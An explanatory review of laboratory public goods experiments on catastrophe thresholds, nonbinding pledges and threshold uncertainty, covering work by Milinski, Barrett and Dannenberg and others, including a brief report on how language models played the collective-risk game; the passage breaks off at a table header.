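# Laboratory experiments on voluntary pledges and catastrophe thresholds in public goods games

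## The public goods game, thresholds and pledges

A public goods game is an experiment in which several people decide how much of their money to give to a pool that benefits every member of the group, including those who give nothing. Economists have used such games for decades to study why people cooperate and why cooperation breaks down. In one branch of this research, the group must collect a certain total, the threshold, or all its members suffer a large loss, which represents a catastrophe, most often dangerous climate change. Players can often pledge an amount beforehand, but the pledges are not binding. The experiments test whether these pledges can prevent the loss, and what happens when nobody knows the exact threshold.

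### A game in which giving never pays

The simplest version has no threshold. It is linear, meaning that every unit in the pool yields the same return however much the group has already collected. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, put people into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens to keep or to contribute to a "project". Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so that a player earned

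20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contribution of the group.

If all four give everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If nobody gives, each ends with 20. A token in the project creates 1.6 tokens for the group, but the giver gets back only 0.4 and so loses 0.6. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the three givers end with 24 each. Economists call it free riding when a player benefits from the project without contributing to it. A player who gives everything while the other three keep everything ends with 8, a case that appears among the worked answers in CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version with the same payoffs.

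| One player's earnings | The other three give 20 each | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 20 | 32 | 8 |
| Gives nothing | 44 | 20 |

In either column, the player earns 12 more by giving nothing. Nobody giving is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Yet all four would be better off if all gave, which makes the game a prisoners' dilemma.

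### A threshold and a loss

In the threshold version of the game, the four players still hold 20 each, but the pool pays nothing back. The group must contribute 24 in total, and if it falls short, every player loses 12.

| One player's earnings | The other three give 6 each | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Gives nothing | 8 | 8 |

A player's best choice now depends on what the others give. A player who expects 6 from each of them should also give 6, because that brings the total to 24. A player who expects nothing from them should give nothing, since 20 is not enough to reach 24 alone and a contribution would only add to the loss. There are two Nash equilibria in which everyone acts alike: nobody gives, or everyone gives just enough. All four players prefer the second, but none can bring it about alone. This is a coordination game, in which players want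 to match what the others do.

The better equilibrium exists only if the loss is large enough. If the loss were 5 instead of 12, no player would pay 6 to avoid it. For a six-player game in which the loss is uncertain, Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) gave the condition in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*: what a player keeps after contributing must be worth at least as much as the gamble of contributing nothing and perhaps suffering the loss. In their symmetric treatment (one version of the experiment), each player held €40 and an equal share of the threshold was €20. If the group missed the threshold, there was a two-in-three chance that every player would lose three quarters of what they had left. A player in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep €20 on average, the same amount a contributor in a successful group kept for certain. Someone indifferent to risk would therefore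 have found the two equilibria equally good.

Players can also reach a threshold with unequal shares. In the example above, three players could give 8 each and the fourth nothing. Each of the three would end with 12, more than the 8 left after a failure, so none would gain by stopping. The free rider would end with 20. Players who agree that the group must succeed can therefore still disagree over who pays. They need an obvious solution to settle on, which game theorists, after Thomas Schelling, call a focal point. In *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, a review of climate games, Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016) argue that fear of catastrophe makes the threshold a focal point.

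Much also depends on whether contributions are refunded when the group fails. In the table, a player who gives 6 to a failing group ends with 2, worse off than those who gave nothing. A refund would bring that player back to 8 and remove the risk of contributing for nothing. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, explain that in theory a refund can make the efficient equilibrium easier to reach, although equilibria with free riding remain. In the laboratory, however, Cartwright and Stepanova (2015) found that a refund raised efficiency only when players' starting money was small relative to the threshold. They argue that it can help only where many groups would otherwise move towards giving nothing. The catastrophe games modelled on climate change offer no refund because a country cannot recover what it spent on cutting emissions if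 the others fail to cut theirs.

Players don't always find a good equilibrium when one exists. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) set a minimum project size in a one-shot game. Players often failed to coordinate, and the thresholds the experimenters imposed were ineffective at best and often made matters worse. This held over a range of thresholds and refund rates. These thresholds determined whether a group received a benefit, and players may coordinate better when they face a loss.

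### What a pledge can do in theory

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. A nonbinding pledge is cheap talk, and in theory its effect depends on which of the two games the players are playing.

Suppose the four players in the linear game all pledge 20. If the others honor their pledges, a player earns 32 by giving and 44 by keeping the money. If the others give nothing, the player earns 8 by giving and 20 by keeping it. Keeping the money earns 12 more either way, so the pledges give nobody a reason to act differently. Players also learn nothing about each other from the pledges, because a free rider wants the others to give too and would make the same promise.

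In the threshold game, the same pledges can matter. If all four players pledge 6 and believe one another, each earns 14 by giving 6 and only 8 by keeping it, so each wants to honor the pledge. The pledges solve the players' problem of not knowing what to expect of one another. Theory allows this outcome but does not guarantee it, because it is also an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the pledges and give nothing. A player might also pledge too little in the hope that the others will make up the difference, and someone who expects the group to fail loses nothing by pledging a fair share and then keeping the money.

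### Laboratory method

Experimenters pay participants in cash according to how they play, so both generosity and mistakes cost them money. Fischbacher and Gächter recruited 140 undergraduates in Zurich, none of them studying economics, and seated them at computers in separate cubicles. Nobody could start until everyone had answered ten questions about the rules correctly. A session took about 90 minutes and paid 35 Swiss francs on average, roughly $30. Experimenters usually describe the game in neutral terms, such as tokens and projects, because words such as "cooperate" might hint at what they hope to see. Some climate games use less neutral terms. In one that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, players pay into a "climate account".

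Experimenters assign players to groups at random and keep them anonymous. In a one-shot game, players decide only once, so they have no reason to build a reputation or punish someone later. In a repeated game, they play several rounds and learn the results as they go. Experimenters either keep the groups fixed or, as in Zurich, reshuffle them after every round to limit these motives.

Group members who see one another's pledges or past contributions influence one another, so their choices are not independent observations. For this reason, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, analysed group averages when they measured how giving changed over time. Their 616 participants formed 154 groups. Similarly, 100 students in groups of ten give only ten data points. With so few groups, large differences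 in success rates can arise by chance. If five out of ten groups avoid catastrophe in one treatment and eight out of ten in another, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

### How much people give

In the linear game, selfish and well-informed players would give nothing from the first round. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 linear games with 17,940 participants and found that players gave on average 49% of the money available in the first round. Giving then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, which would bring it to about 27% by the tenth round. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) observe in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that giving rarely disappears altogether.

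One explanation starts from people's preferences. Fischbacher and Gächter showed each participant a table of the 21 possible average contributions of the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens, and asked how much they would contribute in each case. The answers could affect real earnings because one randomly chosen member of each group had their contribution set by their table. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 23% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Most of the rest increased their contributions as the others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they reduced them. Chaudhuri's (2010) survey of the field, *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, likewise reports that many participants contribute more when they believe the group will give more.

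The same people then played ten rounds, and contributions fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter attribute this to most conditional cooperators only partly matching what others give. These players give a little less than they expect from the others, see a lower total than they expected, lower their expectations for the next round, and again give a little less than they expect. In the simulations, contributions declined even in groups with no outright free riders.

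A rival explanation is that many players misunderstand the game and give less as they learn what giving costs them. Burton-Chellew and West reasoned that players should learn this faster in smaller groups and with lower returns, because their own choices then account for more of the variation in their earnings. Giving did fall faster in those games. Burton-Chellew and Guérin had participants play one round with computers, which cannot benefit from contributions, and 82% still contributed. In rounds with real people, giving fell by 3.6 points a round among players who saw only their own earnings, compared with 1.9 among players who saw only what the others gave.

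Others dispute this reading. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to pass a quiz before playing, found very few who misunderstood the game, and concluded that social preferences drive giving between humans. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that in one of the two studies, 74% of those who had passed the quiz still wrongly answered a question on whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategy would earn them the most and detected no effect on contributions. Confusion and social preferences probably both play a part. Confusion is too common to ignore, but if it alone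 explained contributions, telling players the most profitable strategy should have changed how much they gave.

The dispute matters for pledges. If people give because they expect others to give, a believable pledge can raise contributions even in a prisoners' dilemma, where standard theory predicts it will have no effect. If early giving is mostly error, a pledge should have less effect. One-shot games would then also be harder to interpret, since players get no practice and some apparent goodwill may be misunderstanding.

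Averages can also hide differences between groups. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran ten rounds with 2,591 Honduran villagers in fixed groups of five. Each player could give up to 12 lempiras a round, in a region where incomes are about 50 lempiras a day. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path, which rarely converged later. Groups in which about 60% of members gave more than the norm at the start were very likely to end on the high path.

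A threshold does not by itself stop cooperation from declining. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers took loans in groups, usually of five, and all members lost access to future credit if their group failed to repay in full, which makes repayment a threshold game with real stakes. Repayment rates started high and fell during each loan. They rose by about 4 percentage points on average when a new loan began and staff reminded members of their duties, but after each restart they fell faster than before. Borrowers said in interviews that they grew "tired of paying".

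### The climate background

Economists combined thresholds and pledges in one game because of climate diplomacy. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 set 2 °C of warming as the danger line, which turned a problem of gradual damage into something like a threshold that all countries had to stay below together. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept that goal, with 1.5 °C as the preferred limit, and left each country to announce its own contribution, subject to review. Waichman and colleagues note that it sets no individual emission targets and no sanctions for countries that fall short. Hurlstone and colleagues put the warming implied by the first round of pledges at about 2.7 °C, and add that countries did not state their pledges in a common measure, which made it hard to judge whether any country was offering a fair share. Negotiators were thus relying on nonbinding pledges and mutual scrutiny to keep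 warming below a threshold that scientists could not locate exactly. Experimenters could reproduce each of these features with students and small sums of money.

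## Groups that know where the threshold lies

Most catastrophe games are based on an experiment that Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) reported in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds they chose, without communicating, whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and after every round they saw what each of the others had paid. The threshold was €120, half the group's money. If a group reached it, the players took home whatever they had kept. If it fell short, all six faced the same chance of losing everything they had left. That chance was 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment, and ten groups played each treatment.

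| Chance of loss | Groups that reached €120 | Average total | Player keeps after a fair share and success | Player can expect to keep if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | about €118 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | about €92 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | none | about €73 | €20 | €36 |

A fair share is €2 a round, or €20 over the game. When the risk of loss is 90%, players who each give a fair share and reach the target keep five times as much as they could expect to keep if nobody gave. At 50% the two outcomes are equal on average, and at 10% players do better to give nothing and take the risk. Groups succeeded less often as the risk fell. Players at 10% still gave about €12 each for no return, which reduced what they could expect to keep from €36 to about €25.

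In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) worked out every equilibrium of this game for players who care only about their average earnings. Either nobody gives, or the group gives exactly €120 and no player gives more than €40 times the chance of loss. At that cap, a player would earn just as much on average by giving nothing and risking the loss. When the chance of loss is 10%, the cap is €4 a player, so the group would raise at most €24. At 50% the cap is €20, so the group can reach the threshold only if everyone gives €20. At 90% it is €36, which allows many divisions, such as four players giving €30 each and two giving nothing.

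### Why half the groups failed at 90%

The five groups that failed at 90% narrowly missed the threshold. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, a modelling study of when players contribute, describes a near miss as the worst possible result. If six players give €19 each, they raise €114. Each has €21 left and a one-in-ten chance of keeping it, which is worth €2.10 on average. They could have expected €4 each if nobody had given anything. If each had given one more euro, the group would have reached the threshold and each player would have kept €20.

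The timing of contributions helps explain these failures. A group must contribute an average of €12 a round to reach the threshold. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 2008 groups gave less than that until late in the game, and that those that succeeded caught up in the last rounds. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* (2025), Milinski and Innocenti repeated the 90% treatment with 30 groups of students in Nottingham, using pounds instead of euros. Contributions were again late, staying below £12 a round until round 8, and at least nine groups missed the threshold.

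Players are tempted to wait because they can give nothing now and still give €4 later, and by then the others may have covered the gap. But waiting makes the end of the game harder. Suppose a group has €104 before the last round. If all six players give their usual €2, the total is €116 and the group fails. To succeed, some of them must give €4, and without communication they cannot agree on who.

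In Waichman and colleagues' symmetric treatment, 13 of 21 groups could still reach the threshold when the last round began, and five of those 13 failed.

Some players also give little from the start. In the Nottingham repeat of the 2008 game, 65 of the 180 players gave less than £20 in total, and a player's first-round choice predicted that total well. Milinski and Innocenti call them extortioners, because their steady low giving leaves the others to choose between paying more and probably losing everything. Paying more is usually the better choice. If one player gives nothing, the other five can pay £24 each and keep £16, far more than the £4 they could expect if nobody gave anything. Across the whole experiment, groups with more low contributors failed more often, and when there were four or five, the rest generally could not make up the difference. One group with four succeeded because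 one of the other two members gave all £40 and the other gave £28.

The word "extortioner" implies more intent than the data can establish. A player who gave £18 falls into the same class as one who gave nothing, and some low contributors may have misjudged how much the group still needed, since the screen did not show the running total. Free riding creates a shortfall in these games, and some groups fail to make it up because players have no way to agree on who should contribute more.

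### Repeating the 90% treatment

The failure rate in the 90% game varies between experiments. Five of the ten groups failed in 2008, but all 24 groups with equal starting money succeeded when Vicens and colleagues ran the game at a fair in Barcelona in December 2015, with visitors aged 11 to 73. Chance does not explain the difference, because if both experiments had the same underlying failure rate, all five failures would occur in the 2008 groups only about once in 1,100 times.

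The Barcelona groups gave more than €12 a round from the beginning. On average, including groups whose members had unequal amounts of money, they reached the threshold in round 9, so they had no gap to fill at the last minute. Knowledge of climate change can't have been the cause, because 91% of participants failed basic questions about it. Only about a third expected at the start to reach the goal.

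A likelier cause is what players were shown. In Barcelona, tablets showed the group's total after every round, along with what each player had given so far. In Nottingham, players used pen and paper and had to add up the contributions themselves. However, none of these experiments varied only the display, and the players in the two cities also differed in age and background.

The payoff from success also affects how often groups reach the threshold. Waichman and colleagues first ran a pilot in which reaching the threshold clearly paid better than giving nothing, and nearly all groups succeeded. They then made cooperation only break even, because an experiment in which almost every group succeeds can't show what helps or hinders success. The 38% success rate in their symmetric treatment should therefore be compared with the 2008 treatment with a 50% chance of loss, where one group in ten succeeded,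 rather than with the 90% treatment.

Language models respond less to the chance of loss than people do. Huynh and colleagues had five commercial models play the 2008 game in groups of six copies, at eleven levels of risk from zero to certainty. Four of the models gave roughly the fair share at every level above zero, and four of the five still gave when the risk was zero and contributions could achieve nothing. Several correctly identified which strategy earned more at a given risk, yet hardly changed what they gave. The original prompt included two hints at an equal split and a statement that players "must" reach the threshold, but neither removing the hints nor using neutral wording changed the pattern. Most of the models did give less at zero risk when told that only their own cash mattered. When the researchers mixed two models in one group, a single player that stopped giving in the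 last round often made the group fail if the others gave exactly their fair share, much as happens among people.

### Intermediate targets

If groups fail because they leave too much to the end, an earlier deadline might help. Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke (2011) tested this in *Cooperative interaction of rich and poor can be catalyzed by intermediate climate targets*, with 57 groups of six and the same threshold of €120. They gave each player spending money to contribute from and a separate endowment, which the player had a 90% chance of losing if the group missed the threshold. Rich players had €40 to spend and a €60 endowment, while poor players had €20 and €30. Some groups were all rich, some were all poor, and others had three of each.

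Without a deadline, all of the rich groups, 60% of the mixed groups and none of the poor groups succeeded. In a successful group, a rich player who gave a fair share was left with €80, compared with an expected €46 if nobody gave. A poor player who gave a fair share was left with €30, compared with an expected €23, but had to give all of their spending money.

In the other treatments, groups had to collect €60 by the end of round 5. If they missed this intermediate target, each remaining round carried a 20% chance of a "climate event" that took a tenth of both sums. Players gave more in the first half, and rich players in mixed groups made up for what the poor did not give. Nearly all mixed groups met the intermediate target. Contributions then dropped, and the final results were only slightly better than in the treatments without an intermediate target. Two thirds of the mixed groups and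 three of the nine poor groups reached €120. With so few groups, either gain could be due to chance.

Milinski and Innocenti set four intermediate targets, in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. In one treatment, each missed target cost every player £1. In another, the losses rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Each treatment had 30 groups, and those that missed the final threshold had a 90% chance of losing everything. Giving rose before the deadlines and fell between them. Money paid early also counted towards the final threshold, so meeting the targets cost nothing extra. Even so, only nine groups met all four targets when the losses were constant, and twelve when they rose. Groups reached the final threshold about as often as groups with no intermediate targets.

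The rising losses may have partly defeated their purpose by taking money that players could otherwise have contributed. A group that missed every target lost £29 a player, and all four groups that suffered both of the largest losses failed. In both experiments, deadlines led players to contribute earlier but did not settle who would pay the rest, and players who meant to give little could continue to do so.

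### Unequal wealth and unequal losses

In the 2008 game every player has the same money and the same amount to lose, so an equal split is the obvious solution. Countries differ in both respects, and experiments that include these differences have had conflicting results. Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013), in *Combined inequality in wealth and risk leads to disaster in the climate change game*, found that unequal starting money reduced success, and that success fell much further when the poor players also faced the higher chance of loss. Tavoni and colleagues (2011) likewise found that, when players could not communicate, inequality cut the share of successful groups from 50% to 20%. Brown and Kroll (2017), as reported by Waichman and colleagues, found no such harm, and in Waichman's own experiment unequal groups did better than equal ones. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When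 Fairness Is Not Enough*, studied only unequal groups, each with two rich and two poor players.

| Experiment | What differed between players | Success in equal groups | Success in unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | Starting money | 87% | 62% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | Starting money and chance of loss, higher for the poor | 87% | below 62% |
| Brown and Kroll | Starting money | 60% | 70% |
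| Waichman and colleagues | Starting money, €48 or €32 | 38% | 57% |
| Waichman and colleagues | Share of money lost, 90% or 60% | 38% | 67% |
| Waichman and colleagues | Both, with the poor losing the larger share | 38% | 59% |
| Vicens and colleagues | Starting money, €20 to €60 | 100% | 100% |
| Malthouse and colleagues | Starting money, £20 or £10 | none studied | 75% to 90% |

The results disagree partly because the equal groups' success rates differed, and inequality has much less room to improve on 87% than on 38%. Sampling error also matters, since Waichman and colleagues had only 21 or 22 groups per treatment. Only their comparison between 38% and 67% came near statistical significance, and chance alone would produce such a gap 6% of the time. They suggest that people forgive small departures from a fair share more readily when players differ, whereas in equal groups anyone who gives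 less than €20 is plainly breaking a rule and the others refuse to make up the shortfall. Results from the last round fit this account, as 12 of the 13 groups with unequal money that could still succeed did so, compared with eight of 13 such equal groups. But Reindl (2022) found that unequal exposure to loss had no effect on success, so the benefit of inequality remains doubtful.

The results conflict most sharply for groups in which the poor also have more to fear. Burton-Chellew's rich players gave proportionally less when they were less at risk, which fits theory better than Waichman's result. In Waichman's version, a rich player started with €48 and had a two-in-three chance of losing 60% of it, while a poor player started with €32 and had the same chance of losing 90%. Both therefore had an expected loss of €19.20. If nobody pays more than that, six players raise at most €115.20 and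 miss the threshold. Yet 59% of these groups reached it, with the rich giving about €25 each. They may have disliked the risk enough to pay extra for safety, or cared about the others. It could matter that Burton-Chellew varied the chance of suffering a loss, while Waichman kept the chance the same for everyone and varied the size of the loss. A rich player who will probably escape may find it easier to ignore the danger than one who will suffer alongside the rest.

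The experiments also differ in whether poor players gave a larger share of their money than rich ones. Malthouse and colleagues recruited 240 people online and put them in groups of four with a threshold of £30. Groups that missed it had a 50% chance of losing everything. Poor players gave 62% of their money on average and rich players 48%. Before playing, participants had said that a fair total was £7.50 from a rich player and £4.04 from a poor one, which would bring a group to only about £23. Poor players did most to close that gap. They gave 68% of their money in successful groups and 40% in failed ones, while the rich gave 49% and 41%. Whether players had earned their wealth in an arithmetic task or won it in a lottery made no difference to contributions. In Barcelona, too, the poorest players gave about 71% of their money and the richest 47%. But in Waichman's successful groups with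 unequal money, rich and poor gave nearly equal proportions.

The choices on offer probably explain much of this. Malthouse's players could give £0, £0.75 or £1.50 a round, whatever their wealth. The simplest way to reach the £30 target would have been for all four to choose the middle option every round, which would have taken 75% of the poor players' money and 37.5% of the rich players'. Barcelona's options also did not increase with wealth, and giving €2 every round would have taken everything from a player who started with €20. Waichman's players could give up to a tenth of their own starting money each round, which made proportional sharing easier to find.

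### When groups avert a known threshold

The chance of loss needed to make contributing worthwhile depends on how much it costs to avoid the loss. When avoiding it costs half of everyone's money, contributing only breaks even with accepting a 50% chance of loss, and one group in ten succeeded under these conditions in 2008. Malthouse's groups also faced a break-even choice, but 48 of 60 succeeded. These groups were smaller, and their players saw before each round how much the group still needed. Before the game, all players had also answered a question about how much each would have to give on average, so they had an obvious amount to settle on.

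A threshold can also be worth reaching but impractical to reach, as it was for the poor groups that would have had to spend all they had. In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), eight of ten groups reached a known threshold after exchanging pledges, while 64% did in another game where the known threshold was costly. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups also did better when players could send less formal messages about how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders did not change, but the more cooperative players were less inclined to give up when their group fell behind.

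Groups are therefore likely to meet a known threshold when missing it would very probably cost each member much more than a fair share of the contributions, when members can afford that share, and when they have some way to decide who pays what.

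## Why not knowing the threshold undoes cooperation

The groups described so far knew exactly how much they had to raise. Governments facing dangerous climate change know neither the exact threshold nor how bad it would be to cross it. In theory, these two uncertainties affect cooperation very differently.

Under impact uncertainty, players know where the threshold lies but not how large the loss from missing it will be. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett gives the Millennium Bug as an example. Everyone knew when old computer programs might fail, but nobody knew how much damage the failures would do. Under threshold uncertainty, players know only the range in which the threshold lies. Barrett's example is the polar ice sheets, which ancient climate records suggest would disappear at some carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts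 per million.

Players who care only about their average earnings should not mind impact uncertainty as long as the average loss stays the same. To them, a certain loss of €15 and a loss that could be anything from €10 to €20 are equally worth avoiding. Groups in the 2008 game gave less when the chance of loss fell from 90% to 10%, but this also made the expected loss much smaller. Threshold uncertainty is more damaging because it changes what a player's contribution achieves.

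### The model

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) turned this theory into a game that students could play, adding a threshold and a loss to the linear game.

Each of N players can contribute cheap units, which cost cA each, and expensive units, which cost cB each. Both kinds count equally towards the group's total, Q, and each unit returns b to every player. If Q falls short of the threshold, each player loses X. The cheap units represent ordinary emission cuts, and the expensive ones represent machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The return b represents the benefit of slowing gradual warming, and X represents the damage from crossing a tipping point.

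In the laboratory, ten players each had ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1. Each chip contributed returned €0.05 to every player, or €0.50 to the group. A catastrophe cost each player €15.

Without a threshold, the game is a prisoners' dilemma. A cheap chip costs €0.10 (cA) and earns the group €0.50 (bN), but only €0.05 (b) of that goes to the player who contributes it. The group does best if everyone contributes all their cheap chips, but each player does best by contributing none. Nobody should contribute an expensive chip, which costs €1 (cB) and also earns the group only €0.50. The payoffs therefore satisfy cB > bN > cA > b.

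A threshold can make the expensive chips worth buying. The cheap chips add up to only 100, so a group that has to reach 150 also needs 50 expensive ones. An equal share is then ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6 in total. If the other nine players give their shares, a player who gives nothing saves €6 but forgoes €0.75 in returns and suffers the €15 loss. Each player therefore wants to give an equal share if the others do. Any loss above €5.25 would have the same effect.

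### What changes when the threshold is uncertain

Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax, with every value equally likely. If the group's total falls within this range, the chance of catastrophe is

(Qmax − Q) / (Qmax − Qmin).

Each extra unit lowers that chance by 1/(Qmax − Qmin). If the range is 100 to 200 chips, each chip lowers it by one percentage point. A player's expected earnings, leaving aside the starting money, are

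b × Q − cost of own units − X × (Qmax − Q) / (Qmax − Qmin).

For the group, an expensive chip is now a bargain. It costs €1 and returns €0.50 in total. It also removes a one-in-a-hundred chance that ten people each lose €15, which is worth €1.50 on average. The group thus gets back €2 for every €1 it spends, all the way up to the 200th chip, so it should contribute everything and remove the risk completely. More generally, if each player has qA cheap units and these cannot reach Qmin by themselves, full safety is best for the group when

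N × X ≥ (cB − bN) × (Qmax − N × qA).

The left side is the total loss avoided, and the right side is the net cost of the expensive units. With the laboratory values, the loss avoided is €150 and the net cost is €50.

The player who buys the chip sees a different calculation. The chip costs €1, returns €0.05 and lowers that player's own expected loss by €0.15. Withholding it therefore gains the player €0.80. Even if everyone else contributes fully, a player will do the same only if

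X ≥ (cB − b) × (Qmax − Qmin).

For a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to be at least €95. It was €15.

Full cooperation therefore breaks down. If one player keeps all ten expensive chips while the others give everything, that player gains €8 on average and each of the others loses €2. The player still gives the cheap chips, because each costs €0.10 and brings back €0.20. But if all ten players reason this way, the total drops to 100 and catastrophe is certain. Giving a few more or fewer cheap chips then no longer affects the risk. Each cheap chip returns only half its price to the giver, so players stop giving those as well, and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to give anything.

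| Threshold | Loss per player that makes full cooperation best for the group | Loss per player that also makes it a Nash equilibrium | Loss in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | €2.50 | €5.25 | €15 |
| Anywhere from 100 to 200 | €5 | €95 | €15 |

Barrett attributes the difference to deterrence. When players know the threshold, a group that has just reached it would suffer the whole loss if any member gave slightly less, so every member has a strong reason not to free ride. When they know only a wide range, giving slightly less makes catastrophe only slightly more likely, which is too weak a deterrent. Uncertainty raises the best total for the group from 150 to 200, but lowers the total selfish players will give from 150 to nothing.

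### The dividing line

The condition for a Nash equilibrium also gives the widest range at which full cooperation can hold:

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X / (cB − b).

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, call the right side the dividing line. With the laboratory values, it is €15 / €0.95, or 15.8 chips. Players face a coordination game, where success is possible but not assured, if the range is narrower than this, and a prisoners' dilemma if it is wider.

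The line rises with the size of the loss. With a loss of €30, it would be at 31.6 chips, so players facing a worse catastrophe can cooperate despite knowing less about where the threshold lies. Cheaper technology also raises the line. If expensive chips cost €0.60 instead of €1, it would be at 27.3 chips. The formula does not include the number of players. In a larger group, each chip protects more people, which gives the group more reason to buy it but does not increase the buyer's own benefit.

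A range of 100 chips is far beyond the dividing line. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested narrower ranges, on both sides of it.

### The 2012 experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg ran the first test of the theory at the University of Magdeburg, with 400 students in groups of ten. Each of the four treatments had ten groups. In one, players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. The last treatment combined the two uncertainties.

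Each student started with €11 worth of chips and another €20 that they could not spend, so nobody could finish in debt. A spinning wheel on the computer screen picked the unknown values at the end, and the students tried it out beforehand to see that every value was equally likely. They then answered questions about the rules and played five practice rounds, each with different partners, before the one game that counted. The instructions did not mention climate change.

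In that game, each player first proposed a total contribution for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. The players then chose simultaneously how much to give.

| Treatment | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average group total | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
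|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 18% | none |
| Both uncertain | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 25% | none |

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it. When they did not, 16 of 20 groups gave so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four lowered its probability to 93%, 91%, 86% and 80%, but a wheel spin then produced a catastrophe in all four. These differences are too large to attribute to small samples, because if both kinds of group had been equally likely to succeed, a gap as large as eight successes in ten groups versus none would appear less than once in a thousand times.

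Impact uncertainty did not harm cooperation, as the theory predicts. But this was a fairly easy test, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above the €5.25 needed to make a fair share worth giving. If some possible losses had been too small to be worth avoiding, players might have disagreed about whether to contribute at all.

A known threshold left little room for error. Both failures in the certainty treatment happened because one player gave far less than the group had been led to expect. The other players were already giving close to the minimum and could not react because everyone chose at the same time.

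Groups failed under threshold uncertainty, as the theory predicted, but players gave more than it predicted. Selfish players should have given nothing, and only about 30% of players did. Slightly more gave exactly ten chips, most likely the cheap ones. Ten cheap chips cost €1 and return €0.50 to the giver, so players could show some goodwill at a net cost of only €0.50. Very few gave many more than ten, and only two of the 100 players in this treatment gave all 20.

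### What the pledges were for

Players pledged slightly more when the threshold was uncertain than when they knew it. With an uncertain threshold, groups on average proposed 166 chips and pledged 158, but gave 77. Groups that knew the threshold gave slightly more than they had pledged, because some players added chips in case others fell short.

Afterwards, Barrett and Dannenberg asked the students to explain their choices in their own words. Among those who knew both the threshold and the loss, 71% said they had used their pledge to signal what they would actually give or to build trust. When the threshold was uncertain, only 24% said this, while 66% said they had pledged to get others to contribute. With a known threshold, 83% of players proposed a group total of exactly 150. With an uncertain one, only 29% proposed 200, the total that was best for the group. Many of the others thought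 a lower target would be more realistic and so more likely to encourage people to give.

Students' reasons for what they gave also differed between the two conditions. Under certainty, 56% said they wanted to give a fair share or keep their pledge. Under threshold uncertainty, the most common answers were that the chips were cheap, that they had given up on the others or did not trust them, and that they wanted to earn as much as possible.

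Differences in character do not explain this, because students in all four treatments reported about the same level of trust in people generally. They differed sharply in how much they had trusted their own group to keep its pledges. Under certainty, 47% said "very much" and 2% "not at all", compared with 10% and 41% under threshold uncertainty. The students answered after seeing what everyone had given, so the outcome may have changed how some of them remembered their trust. But their answers fit the incentives, since breaking a pledge costs a player money when the threshold is known and saves money when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range.

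### Gradual and dangerous climate change

In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether having a threshold still makes a difference if uncertainty about it turns the game back into a prisoners' dilemma. They had another 100 students play the same game without a threshold and compared the results with two of the 2012 treatments. The version without a threshold represents gradual climate change, in which every contribution helps a little and nothing sudden happens.

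| | No threshold | Threshold from 100 to 200 | Threshold known to be 150 |
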